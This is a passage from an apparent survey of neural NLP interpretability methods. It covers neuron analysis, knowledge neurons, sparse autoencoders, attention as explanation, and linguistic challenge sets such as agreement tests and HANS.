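A number unit can carry the subject's number past other nouns only if its forget gate $f_t$ stays near 1, which preserves the old content, and its input gate $i_t$ stays near 0, which keeps a new noun from overwriting it. A linear regression with an L2 penalty, trained to predict each word's depth in the syntax tree, gave some units unusually large weights. One of them, unit 1150, was active from the subject to the verb and then dropped sharply. Its connections to the forget gates of both number units were exceptionally positive and those to their input gates exceptionally negative, so the number units keep their stored content while unit 1150 is active.

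This explains how the information reaches the verb, which a correlation alone would not do. The evidence for unit 1150 is weaker than for the number units because the ablation test covered all the syntax units together. The study also found ten units that follow the number of the most recent noun. A probe could decode the subject's number from the rest of the network only until another noun appeared. Although number could be decoded in many places, the long-distance cases depended on two units.

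As with pruning attention heads, ablating units one at a time will miss a unit that has a working copy elsewhere. Testing every pair of units in this LSTM would take 844,350 ablations, and there are too many larger groups to test them all, so researchers must use approximate searches.

### Controlling translations

In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) looked for important neurons without labels. They assumed that separately trained models learn similar things, so a neuron that closely matches one in another model is probably important. They trained 18 LSTM models, three for each of five target languages and three that reproduced the English input. They then ranked the 500 neurons in the encoder's top layer by their highest correlation with any neuron in another model.

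Erasing the top 50 neurons lowered the BLEU score by 15 to 20 points, compared with 2 to 3 points for the bottom 50. Many of the highest-ranked neurons tracked simple properties, such as position in the sentence, which accounted for 92% of the variation in one neuron, and the identity of the word, which accounted for 94% in another. One neuron in an English-Arabic model tracked tense, with positive values on present-tense verbs and negative values on past-tense ones. Other translation models had close counterparts to this neuron, but models that only copied English had much weaker ones, which suggests that the need to translate tense produced it.

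Bau and colleagues changed neurons to control the output of an English-Spanish model. Setting a single neuron to a new value turned past tense into present in 67% of cases and present into past in 49%. In another 42% of the present-tense cases, the verb aligned with no tensed word, so it was easier to remove the old tense than to produce the new one. Changing five neurons per property altered number in 37% of cases and gender in only 21%, and Bau and colleagues suspect that these two properties are spread over more neurons. Sajjad and colleagues report the success with tense but omit these rates, which makes control look more reliable than it was.

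### Does a good ranking find the neurons a model uses?

Researchers usually checked a ranking of neurons by giving the top neurons to the probe that had produced it. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) object that the resulting accuracy depends on both the quality of the ranking and the quality of the probe. To separate the two, they tested each of two probes with the other's ranking, as well as with reversed and random rankings. They also added Probeless, a ranking method that needs no probe. For two labels, such as past-tense and present-tense verbs, it sorts neurons by how much their average values differ between the labels.

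They tested 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer on multilingual BERT. In just under half, as expected, top-ranked neurons did better than random ones, and random ones did better than bottom-ranked ones, with both probes. In many others, one probe did better with random or even bottom-ranked neurons than the other did with its own top-ranked neurons. The Gaussian probe was often more accurate, but it was also less selective, so part of its lead came from memorising words. For small sets of neurons, the linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own.

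Their other objection is that these tests find neurons that encode a property, whether or not the model uses it. To test for use, they shifted the top neurons from their average value for one label towards their average for another. A shift succeeded if it changed only the intended property, for example by turning "makes" into "made". The table gives the success rate in the last layer and the number of neurons changed when changing more stopped helping.

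| Property | Linear ranking | Gaussian ranking | Probeless ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51%, 60 neurons | 41%, 120 neurons | 46%, 30 neurons |
| Spanish number | 23%, 150 neurons | 16%, 140 neurons | 40%, 80 neurons |
| Spanish gender | 26%, 130 neurons | 16%, 110 neurons | 35%, 60 neurons |

Probeless, usually the weakest ranking in the probing tests, mostly comes first here. The Gaussian ranking, which was best in those tests for small sets, mostly comes last. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that Probeless tends to select neurons the model uses. However, their test favours Probeless because it pushes each neuron in proportion to the difference between its averages. Probeless ranks neurons by exactly that difference, so its top neurons get the biggest pushes. Ablation does not have this bias, and it showed no clear differences between the rankings. The study does show that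 a ranking's place in a probing test is a poor guide to its effect on the output.

Ablation had little effect in these experiments. Zeroing about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 usually left the predictions unchanged. The words were visible to the model, which only had to reproduce them, as in part of the amnesic probing study. For Spanish gender in layer 2, zeroing 50 neurons caused errors in 1% of cases, while pushing the same 50 caused errors in 49%, and most of those errors were the intended change.

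### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for neurons that express facts, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. They supposed that feed-forward networks store facts, so they searched the 3,072 intermediate neurons of the feed-forward network in each layer of BERT-base. Each neuron controls how much of a stored vector the network adds to its output.

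BERT has to fill the blank in "The capital of Ireland is ___". Let $P(v)$ be the probability of the right answer when a neuron has the value $v$, and let $\bar{w}$ be its actual value. The neuron's attribution score is

$$\text{Attr} = \bar{w} \int_0^1 P'(\alpha \bar{w})\, d\alpha$$

where $P'$ is the rate at which the probability changes with the neuron's value. The integral adds up these changes as the neuron rises from zero to $\bar{w}$. If only this neuron changes, as in the formula, the total is simply $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$, which is the effect of ablating it. If the probability of "Dublin" is 0.5 normally and 0.3 with the neuron at zero, the score is 0.2.

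For every fact, Dai and colleagues computed scores with several differently worded prompts and kept the neurons that scored at least 20% of the maximum on most prompts. This should remove neurons that respond only to a particular wording. On average, 4.13 neurons per fact remained. They adjusted the threshold until this average lay between two and five, so it is little evidence that facts are highly localised, although it is often cited as such.

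Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their values raised it by 31%. The drop is partly a result of the method, which selects neurons whose removal lowers this probability. A better test, using sentences from the web, found that the neurons were more active on sentences that mentioned both Ireland and Dublin, for instance, than on sentences that mentioned only Ireland (0.485 against 0.019). When Dai and colleagues edited the stored vectors to replace one fact with another, the model ranked the new answer first in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons.

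Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar. In BERT they found one neuron for the singular determiners "this" and "that" and another for the plural "these" and "those", both in the same top layers as the neurons for facts. Zeroing the plural neuron made plural determiners less likely, including ones not used in the search, such as "several". But it reversed at most 5.2% of BERT's choices between the right and the wrong form. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can go with a singular noun but more often goes with a plural one. Niu and colleagues infer that the neurons reflect which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

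Niu and colleagues found similar limits in ROME, a method by Meng and colleagues that edits the weights of a middle layer. ROME changes the targeted answer almost every time. After one edit, GPT-2 XL completed "To treat my toothache, I should see a" with "lawyer", but it still recommended a dentist when the prompt said "tooth pain" instead. Niu and colleagues conclude that the feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

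Part of this dispute is about the word "knowledge". The low success rates show that the final answer does not depend on a handful of neurons, though the model may still use them. The failure with synonyms is more damaging to the original account, because a stored fact about toothache should apply however the prompt is worded. Niu and colleagues also claim that their result refutes the view that syntax is located in lower layers than meaning. That goes too far, since the method examines only neurons at the blank, where the answer has to appear, and probably favours late layers for that reason. Researchers have continued to look for such neurons, including in models that take images as input (*Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering*, 2025).

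### Concentrated or redundant?

Some of the survey's findings suggest that information is concentrated in a few neurons, and others that it is spread over many. Closed categories with few members, such as articles and the months of the year, occupy few neurons, while open ones such as nouns occupy many. Static fastText embeddings need only two neurons for a grammatical property, whereas BERT needs up to 35 for the same accuracy. Durrani and colleagues found that a few layers of XLNet, another transformer, hold most of the neurons for a linguistic property, while in BERT they are spread across the network.

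Dalvi and colleagues estimated in 2020 that 85% of the neurons in pre-trained transformers are redundant, and that at least 92% can be discarded when training a classifier for a particular task on the model's output. Dropout can cause some of this redundancy because it prevents a network from relying on any single neuron. Embeddings trained without dropout had more specialised neurons.

These findings are compatible because a small set of neurons can be enough to predict a property even if hundreds of others contain the same information. But the 92% figure concerns what a new classifier needs, so it does not mean the original model would work with 8% of its neurons.

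### What the survey left open

Sajjad and colleagues end with six open issues:

- Most methods ignore interactions between neurons, although networks spread concepts over groups.
- Researchers look for concepts that people have defined, and a model may have others.
- Few studies check whether the model uses the neurons they find when it makes a prediction.
- There are no standard benchmarks, since nobody knows the correct neurons for a concept, so studies of the same model are hard to compare.
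- Different methods select different neurons, and there is little guidance on which method suits which concept.
- Control of a model through its neurons is at an early stage, and it is unclear which concepts allow it.

*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) addressed the problem of evaluation. The first two issues led many researchers to stop using single neurons as the unit of analysis.

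### From neurons to sparse autoencoders

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons of an image classifier and found that 31% were *polysemantic* in this sense, and the neuron survey reports similar behaviour in language models. A common explanation is that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so each feature is a direction involving many neurons, and each neuron contributes to many features.

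A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that tries to separate these features without labels. It expands a vector $x$ from the original model into a much longer vector $z$ and then reconstructs $x$ from it. A basic version is

$$z = \max(0,\, W_e x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d z$$

and training minimises $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$. The second term is an L1 penalty, which keeps most entries of $z$ at zero. Each entry, called a *latent*, has its own direction in $W_d$, and researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept. They then have to interpret the latents, often from the top-activating examples, as Kádár and colleagues did with neurons.

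If latents correspond to concepts, a probe that uses a few of them should do well. Kantamneni and colleagues compared such probes with ordinary ones trained directly on the model's vectors in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced labels, the SAE probes did worse, and adding them to the available methods slightly lowered performance. They did not find this surprising, since a plain probe with plenty of data can find the right direction without help. Other studies have reported good classification with latents. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, points out that these studies differ in their features, classifiers and baselines, so the results need not conflict. In Kantamneni and colleagues' data, an apparent advantage for SAEs shrank once the plain probe could also combine information from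 all the words of a text.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial data in which the true features are known. Logistic-regression probes detected the 4,096 most frequent features with an average F1 score of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. Noisy labels in real text therefore do not fully explain the gap between probes and SAEs. But the probes had an advantage because they were trained on the true features, which the SAE had to discover. SAEs are attractive mainly because they might reveal concepts nobody thought to label, and a comparison on labelled concepts cannot measure this.

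In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the learned directions matter by comparing ordinary SAEs with versions in which some weights stayed at or near their random starting values, much as earlier researchers had probed untrained networks. Across layers of Gemma 2 and Llama 3, the fully trained SAEs reconstructed the vectors significantly better in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at predicting a concept from a single latent in 21 comparisons, and at changing the model's output in 20. Each comparison had only three training runs per version, so real differences could easily have gone undetected in the rest. Even so, good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's concepts, because SAEs with largely random parts achieved much of the same success at detecting and editing them.

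## Visualization and the reading of attention weights

Researchers can use a ranking of neurons to choose which ones to examine, but they still have to look at what those neurons do. Belinkov and Glass classify heatmaps of activations, plots of attention weights, clusters of similar vectors and interactive tools as visualization methods.

### Heatmaps of activations

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the source code of the Linux kernel. To draw a heatmap for one memory cell, they ran a trained network over a passage and recorded the cell's value after each character. They squeezed the values into the range from −1 to 1 and coloured each character of the passage accordingly, from red to blue.

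One cell started each line with a high value that slowly fell until the line break, so it tracked the length of the line. Another switched on inside quotation marks. In one example it stayed on for about 230 characters, although the model could directly learn dependencies of at most 100 characters during training. Karpathy and colleagues suspect that the cell learned the pattern from short quotations and generalised to longer ones.

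A reader can infer from the picture that the cell's value follows quotation marks in the passage shown, but not that the network needs this cell to predict the closing mark, or that no other cells carry the same information. Such cells are also not typical. In *LSTMVis*, Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) rarely found single cells with a clear meaning in LSTMs trained on text, apart from some for quotation marks, brackets and commas.

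Clustering uses whole vectors instead of single cells. Researchers group similar vectors and compare the groups with linguistic categories, as Elman did with words around 1990. The result is easier to check than a heatmap because they can calculate how well the groups match the categories.

### Alignment matrices

*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) contains the best-known plots of attention. Each plot has a row for each French word and a column for each English word. The brightness of a square shows the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ that the decoder gives to the encoder's state for English word $j$ when it generates French word $i$, from black for 0 to white for 1. A bright diagonal means that the two languages have the same word order. In one plot, the row for "l'" in "l'homme" is bright under both "the" and "man". This makes sense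 because the form of the French article depends on the next word. Bahdanau and colleagues printed four plots and chose three of the sentences at random from those of suitable length, as a precaution against cherry-picking.

A bright square means that the decoder drew on the encoder's state at that position. Each state also contains information about the rest of the sentence, especially the neighbouring words, so a bright square does not show that the decoder used the word at that position. Much of the later dispute about attention stems from this difference between the state and the word.

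### Interactive tools

Strobelt and colleagues designed LSTMVis partly because they were unhappy with heatmaps of whole hidden states. Colour is a poor way to show exact values, large vectors do not fit on the screen, and a heatmap draws attention to neighbouring dimensions although their order is arbitrary. LSTMVis instead plots each dimension as a line across the text. The user selects a phrase and a threshold, and the tool finds the dimensions that stay above the threshold throughout the phrase. It then searches a large text for other passages where the same dimensions are active.

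Selecting "a very marked improvement" in a newspaper text brought up only other noun phrases. This suggested that the LSTM distinguishes noun phrases from verb phrases, but Strobelt and colleagues say the tool cannot confirm such a hypothesis. They tested it separately by plotting the patterns for all the noun and verb phrases in an annotated dataset, and the two fell into different regions.

Their second tool also lets the user intervene. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Seq2Seq-Vis*, work through a German sentence about journeys that begin "when it gets dark in the streets", which a model translated as "when it gets to the streets". An analyst checks each stage of the translation in turn:

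1. The encoder's state for *dunkel* ("dark") is close to its states for similar uses of the word in the training data, so the encoder seems fine.
2. The decoder's states after "gets" resemble states that came before "dark" or "darkness" in training.
3. The attention weight on *dunkel* is high at the right moment.
4. The model gives "to" a slightly higher probability than "dark".
5. The search keeps only a few partial translations at each step, and none of them contains "dark".

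The analyst then forces the model to choose "dark", and the model completes the sentence correctly. This makes the diagnosis convincing because it shows that the model could have produced the right translation if the search had kept that option.

### Do the pictures help?

Belinkov and Glass had objected to informal evaluation, and they could not yet tell how useful the new tools would be. The evidence for LSTMVis was mostly about its popularity. About 5,600 people visited its website in the first week, but only around 10% of users tried the online demo, and most of them used only the datasets from the introductory video.

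The survey names three studies that asked people to judge visualizations. In one of them, *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018), the task had a right answer. The paper's method scores phrases as well as words, so a reader can see "very good" count as positive until "not" reverses it. Singh and colleagues shuffled some of a network's weights, which lowered its accuracy on film reviews from 85.8% to 79.8%, and asked eleven graduate students to identify the better network from explanations of the two networks' predictions. The study compared four explanation methods and also covered images. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, only the new method helped people do better than chance, according to *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (2021). The group was small, but the result suggests that a plausible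 visualization can be useless for telling a good model from a bad one.

The other two studies were about attention. Mullenbach and colleagues had people evaluate highlighted text in medical records. Freeman, Merriman and colleagues (2018), in *Paying Attention to Attention*, highlighted the messages that led a classifier to pass an airline customer from a chatbot to a human agent. In a fifth of these conversations the attention weights were almost equal, so the highlighting did not help. Freeman and colleagues instead used changes in the weights during the conversation. Three reviewers rated each version from 0 to 10 on how well it picked out the influential messages. Such ratings measure whether the highlighting makes sense to people, since a reviewer cannot see which messages the classifier relied on.

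Rogers and colleagues repeat the warning about hand-picked examples. They add that a head's output in BERT goes through further non-linear layers, so its attention weights only partly explain the model's output.

### Other weights, same prediction

By 2019 many papers presented attention weights as an explanation of a model's decision. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this claim on text classification, question answering and natural language inference. Most of their models ran a bidirectional LSTM over the text and then took a weighted average of its states, as Bahdanau and colleagues' decoder does.

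They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, which is how much the prediction responds to a small change in the word's input, and the change in the prediction when they left the word out. If attention identifies the important words, the rankings should be similar. The average rank correlation with gradients was only 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. In a simpler model that processed each word separately before averaging, it was 0.48 to 0.84.

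Next, they kept everything else in the trained model fixed and changed the weights. Shuffling them at random often made little difference to the prediction. They also searched for *adversarial* weights $\tilde\alpha$, as different as possible from the original weights $\alpha$ but with almost the same prediction $\hat y$. In simplified form:

$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \text{JSD}(\tilde\alpha, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\hat y(\tilde\alpha) - \hat y(\alpha)| \le 0.01$$

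The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights on entirely different words. For many texts, the search found adversarial weights whose divergence from the original weights was close to this maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the adversarial weights highlighted "was", but the model predicted a 0.01 probability of a positive review with both sets of weights.

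The last step of the model shows how this can happen. The prediction depends on

$$\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(\theta \cdot h_t)$$

where $\theta$ contains the output layer's parameters and $h_t$ is the LSTM's state at position $t$. If the LSTM has spread the negative verdict over the whole review, so that $\theta \cdot h_t$ is about −4.6 at every position, the prediction is 0.01 whatever the weights are. Positive cases in a task about diagnosing diabetes were an exception. There, a few words probably carried most of the evidence, and moving attention away from them did change the prediction.

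These results justify the conclusion that a heatmap of attention over an LSTM's states may not highlight the words responsible for a prediction, but not that attention is meaningless. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients are not a ground truth either, that a prediction may have several valid explanations, and that the trained model might be very unlikely to produce the adversarial weights.

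### Removing the largest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, applied a less demanding test. They asked only whether the weights correctly rank the states entering the attention layer by importance, whatever words those states represent. Using document classifiers with five or ten possible answers, they set selected weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the model's decision changed.

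In models that attend to sentences, removing the sentence with the highest weight changed the decision more often than removing a random one. But in roughly 86 to 91% of documents, removing the highest-weighted sentence did not change the decision. Redundancy is probably part of the reason, since several sentences in a question about sport may each reveal the topic.

Serrano and Smith then removed items one after another until the decision changed. A good ranking should change the decision after few removals. Ranking by attention usually took fewer removals than a random order, but ranking by gradients often took fewer still. For every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, ranking by gradients took fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many documents as ranking by attention did. In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

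This is stronger evidence than the adversarial weights against ranking by attention, because it concerns the weights the model computed. It also supports Jain and Wallace's suspicion that recurrent encoders are a large part of the problem. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy indicator of importance, a milder claim than the title of Jain and Wallace's paper.

### "Attention is not not Explanation"

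Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison with gradients convincing but objected to the adversarial weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with a component trained jointly with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had bypassed this component and chosen new weights for each text separately. It is not surprising that their search succeeded, since an average film review in their data has 179 words, which gives 179 weights to adjust and only one output to preserve.

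Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, all on classification with LSTMs. First, they replaced the learned attention weights with equal ones. This made almost no difference on two news datasets (F1 of 0.964 against 0.960 on one of them), so those datasets cannot be used to test claims about attention. Second, they trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary from that alone. The weights varied little on short film-review sentences but a lot on the negative diabetes cases.

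For the third test, they trained a simple network that processes each word without its neighbours, and gave it fixed attention weights from elsewhere. If the LSTM's weights are arbitrary, they should not help this network. For the fourth test, they trained a complete adversarial LSTM to imitate the original's predictions on the whole dataset while attending to different words. The table gives F1 scores.

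| Model and source of its weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Review sentences | Full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
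| Simple network, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter found that a simple network performed better with attention weights taken from a trained LSTM than with weights it learned itself. They also tested weights from an adversary, a model trained to match the LSTM's predictions while using different attention weights. These mostly worked poorly, and on both film review datasets they were worse than equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that trained attention captures something real about which words matter.

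However, the fourth test also supports Jain and Wallace. The adversary behind the last row scored 0.905 on full reviews, as good as the original LSTM, with a divergence of 0.615 from the original weights. So a properly trained model can predict equally well while attending to very different positions. The adversary's weights may fail in the simple network because its LSTM has moved the evidence, for example from "waste" to the state at "was", and the simple network benefits only from weights on words that are informative by themselves. The third test therefore shows that ordinary attention tends to pick informative words, but not that the LSTM's prediction depended on them.

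Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that whether attention explains a model's answer depends on what the explanation is for. Highlighting that makes sense to people can be valuable even if other highlighting would do as well, but they advise caution to anyone who wants the one true account of how the model reached its answer. The evidence from trained adversaries is limited to classification. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same method failed to produce attention that differed from the original on question answering and inference.

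### Weights and vector lengths in transformers

These experiments did not cover transformers such as BERT. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of a transformer's attention head for word $i$ as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$$

where $f(x_j)$ is the head's transformed vector for word $j$. A large weight on a short vector contributes little. For example, a weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.5 contributes a vector of length 0.4, while a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 6 contributes one of length 1.2. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore measure the length, or *norm*, of the whole product, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$.

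In BERT-base, the special token SEP gets very large attention weights but contributes little, because its transformed vectors are short. The weights and vector lengths tend to cancel out (their rank correlation is −0.69). This supports Clark and colleagues' guess that attention to SEP serves as a no-op. Common words also contribute less in BERT because their vectors are shorter, rather than because their weights are smaller.

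The norm is a better measure of what enters a head's output, but it does not show whether attention explains a prediction. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel each other, and later layers may not use what a head adds.

Kobayashi and colleagues also returned to alignment in translation, using a German-English transformer. They linked each English word to the German word with the largest weight or norm and compared the links with human annotations. Using norms instead of weights lowered the error rate in the best layer from 29.8% to 25.0%. For both figures, they matched each row of the plot to the English word the decoder had just received, because in the early layers the decoder attends to the German source of that word. When they instead matched each row of weights to the word the decoder was about to produce, as is usual, the best layer had an error rate of 47.7%. Matching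 the rows to the right words therefore lowered the error rate far more than including the norms did.

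## Challenge sets and tests of behaviour

Probes, neuron rankings and attention plots all use a model's internal values. Researchers can also test only the model's output, an approach that Belinkov, Gehrmann and Pavlick called behavioural analysis. The usual tool for behavioural analysis is the challenge set, or test suite. Hard constructions are rare in natural text, so a model can fail on most of them and still score well on an ordinary test set.

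### Test suites of the 1990s

Developers of parsers and grammar checkers used test suites long before neural language models existed. A popular one from Hewlett-Packard, published in 1987, had 3,000 English items. Lehmann, Oepen and colleagues (1996), in *TSNLP*, named four key properties of a test suite:

- **Systematicity:** the items follow an explicit classification of phenomena and vary each one step by step.
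- **Control over data:** items are short, use a small vocabulary and deal with one phenomenon at a time.
- **Negative data:** some items are ungrammatical.
- **Exhaustivity:** the items cover the phenomena as fully as possible.

The TSNLP project produced about 5,000 items each for English, French and German, nearly two-thirds of them ungrammatical. The team made the ungrammatical items by replacing, adding, deleting or moving part of a grammatical one, for example changing "He saw the boy" to "He the boy saw". In a trial, a commercial French grammar checker did well on agreement but often failed to flag ungrammatical sentences. According to *Framework and Resources for Natural Language Parser Evaluation* (2007), TSNLP results were given as separate percentages for grammatical and ungrammatical items. The separation matters because a program that accepted every sentence would score 100% on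 the grammatical items.

Test suites then fell out of use for about two decades. Belinkov and Glass suspect that large-scale quantitative evaluation of statistical systems displaced them. When researchers revived test suites for neural networks, they mostly gave up on exhaustive coverage and tested a few phenomena at a time.

Belinkov and Glass classify the newer sets by task, phenomena, language, size, method of construction and method of evaluation. The method of construction affects both size and the range of phenomena covered. Hand-written sets typically have a few hundred items but cover more varied phenomena, while a program can produce a million items about a single phenomenon. Templates let researchers control the vocabulary, but the sentences sound less natural.

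Researchers have built challenge sets in several ways. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg extracted sentences from Wikipedia for *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (2016). Sennrich inserted errors into good translations for *How Grammatical is Character-level Neural Machine Translation?* (2016). Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues turned ordinary sentences into grammatical but meaningless ones for *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (2018).

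| Criterion | Wikipedia agreement set | Contrastive translations | Four-language agreement set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Predicting the verb or its number | Translation | Language modelling |
| Phenomena | Subject-verb agreement | Agreement, verb particles, negation, names | Several kinds of number agreement |
| Languages | English | English to German | Italian, English, Hebrew, Russian |
| Size | About 1.35 million sentences | About 97,000 pairs | 975 sentences, each with nine nonsense variants |
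| Construction | Automatic extraction | Rules that insert one error | Extraction from annotated text, then random replacement of words |
| Evaluation | Is the right verb form more probable? | Is the correct translation more probable? | Is the right form more probable? Italian speakers for comparison |

### Scoring a minimal pair

A *minimal pair* consists of an acceptable and an unacceptable sentence that differ in one respect, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". A language model that reads from left to right gives a sentence $S$ of $n$ words the probability

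$$P(S) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

The factors for "The cats" are the same in both sentences and can be left out. Suppose the model gives "annoy" a probability of 0.0004 and "annoys" 0.0001, and then gives "Tim" 0.002 after "annoy" and 0.003 after "annoys". The products are 0.0000008 and 0.0000003. The acceptable sentence has the higher probability, so the model is marked correct, regardless of the size of the difference. Linzen et al. and Gulordava et al. used a simpler version that compared only the probabilities of the two verb forms, given the words before them. BERT does not process text from left to right, so researchers usually hide each word in turn and add up the log probabilities of the hidden words.

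The method requires no additional training. In *BLiMP*, Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) contrast it with an earlier collection of sentences labelled acceptable or unacceptable. To use that collection, researchers first had to train a classifier, which, like a probe, might itself have learned the task. But the probability of a sentence also depends on its length and on how common its words are, so the two sentences of a pair have to match in both.

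### Agreement, with and without meaning

Linzen and colleagues kept 90% of their sentences for testing, so that even rare constructions would be well represented. Most of the sentences were easy. Even a network given only the common nouns before the verb predicted the wrong number for the verb in just 4.2% of cases. Because overall accuracy was therefore a poor measure of grammatical ability, they sorted the sentences by the number of *attractors*. These are nouns between the subject and verb that have the opposite number from the subject, like "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table".

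Linzen and colleagues trained an LSTM specifically to predict the verb's number, and it was wrong in 0.83% of sentences overall and 17.6% of those with four attractors. An LSTM of the same size that they trained as a language model was wrong in 6.78% of sentences overall and did worse than chance on the hardest ones. Even a very large language model from Google was wrong in 28.5% of sentences with one attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that learning to predict words is not enough to learn agreement.

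Gulordava and colleagues doubted this conclusion and also worried that a model might get agreement right by relying on word meanings. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", it could choose "bark" because dogs bark and neighbourhoods do not. They therefore replaced every content word with a random one of the same grammatical form. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds", where "finds" must still agree with "It". The table compares their LSTM language models with a 5-gram model, which uses counts of sequences of up to five words.

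| Language | LSTM, ordinary sentences (%) | LSTM, nonsense (%) | 5-gram model, nonsense (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 92.1 | 85.5 | 52.8 |
| English | 81.0 | 74.1 | 43.4 |
| Hebrew | 94.7 | 80.8 | 61.7 |
| Russian | 96.1 | 88.8 | 56.8 |

The LSTMs lost only 7 to 14 points when meaning could no longer help, so they must have learned something about agreement that does not depend on which words usually occur together. The English figures are the least reliable because they come from only 41 original sentences and two constructions. Some of these sentences were ambiguous. For example, "if you have any questions or need" could also end with the noun "needs".

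Gulordava and colleagues also ran their English model on sentences from the Wikipedia set, where it did far better than Google's model and came close to the LSTM trained specifically on number. They attribute the difference to careful tuning. The 2016 failure thus reflected the particular networks tested rather than a limit of language modelling as a way of learning grammar. A failure on any challenge set may likewise be specific to the networks tested.

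### Contrastive translations

BLEU counts only short overlaps with a reference translation, so a wrong verb ending late in a sentence barely changes the score. Sennrich tested whether systems that write German letter by letter are as grammatical as those that write it in larger pieces of words. The two had almost equal BLEU scores. He took human translations, changed one thing in each, such as the number of the verb, and checked whether a system gave the original a higher probability than the altered version.

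The system that used pieces of words got subject-verb agreement right in 93.4% of pairs, and the one that used only letters did so in 91.5%. When more than 15 words separated subject and verb, the gap widened, with scores of 90.7% and 82.3%. The letter-based system did better on unfamiliar names, at 98.3% against 96.1%, and neither difference was visible in the BLEU scores.

A wrong preference does not always lead to a wrong translation, because a system may never consider either sentence of the pair. Sennrich reports costs, which are lower for more probable sentences. For "Robert Lewandowski had the best opportunities in the first half", the letter-based system gave the human translation a cost of 0.551 and the version with a plural verb 0.507, so it failed the item. Its own translation, which used a different word order, had a cost of only 0.046 and contained no mistake. A system can also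 rank a pair correctly but make the same kind of error in its own translation.

### Shortcuts in inference

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, designed a set called HANS around mistakes they expected. The task is natural language inference, and they suspected that models relied on three shortcuts:

| Shortcut: the second sentence follows if it | Example where this fails |
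|---|---|
| uses only words from the first | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. |
| is an unbroken stretch of the first | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. |
| is a complete phrase or clause of the first | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. |

HANS has 30,000 examples generated from templates. The shortcuts give the right answer for half of the examples and the wrong answer for the rest. McCoy and colleagues tested BERT and three older models after training them on MultiNLI. BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test set. On HANS, all four models were nearly always right on the examples where the shortcuts work, but most scores on the others were below 10%, when guessing would give 50%. BERT accepted every inference of the type "The judge called the lawyer, so the lawyer called the judge".

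Yet Goldberg had found that BERT is good at verb agreement, which requires telling the subject from other nouns. McCoy and colleagues therefore think that BERT had information about subjects and objects but had not learned from MultiNLI to use it for inference. MultiNLI's training data contained 2,158 examples that supported the word-overlap shortcut and only 261 that contradicted it. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples similar to those in HANS, BERT did very well on HANS and no worse on MultiNLI.

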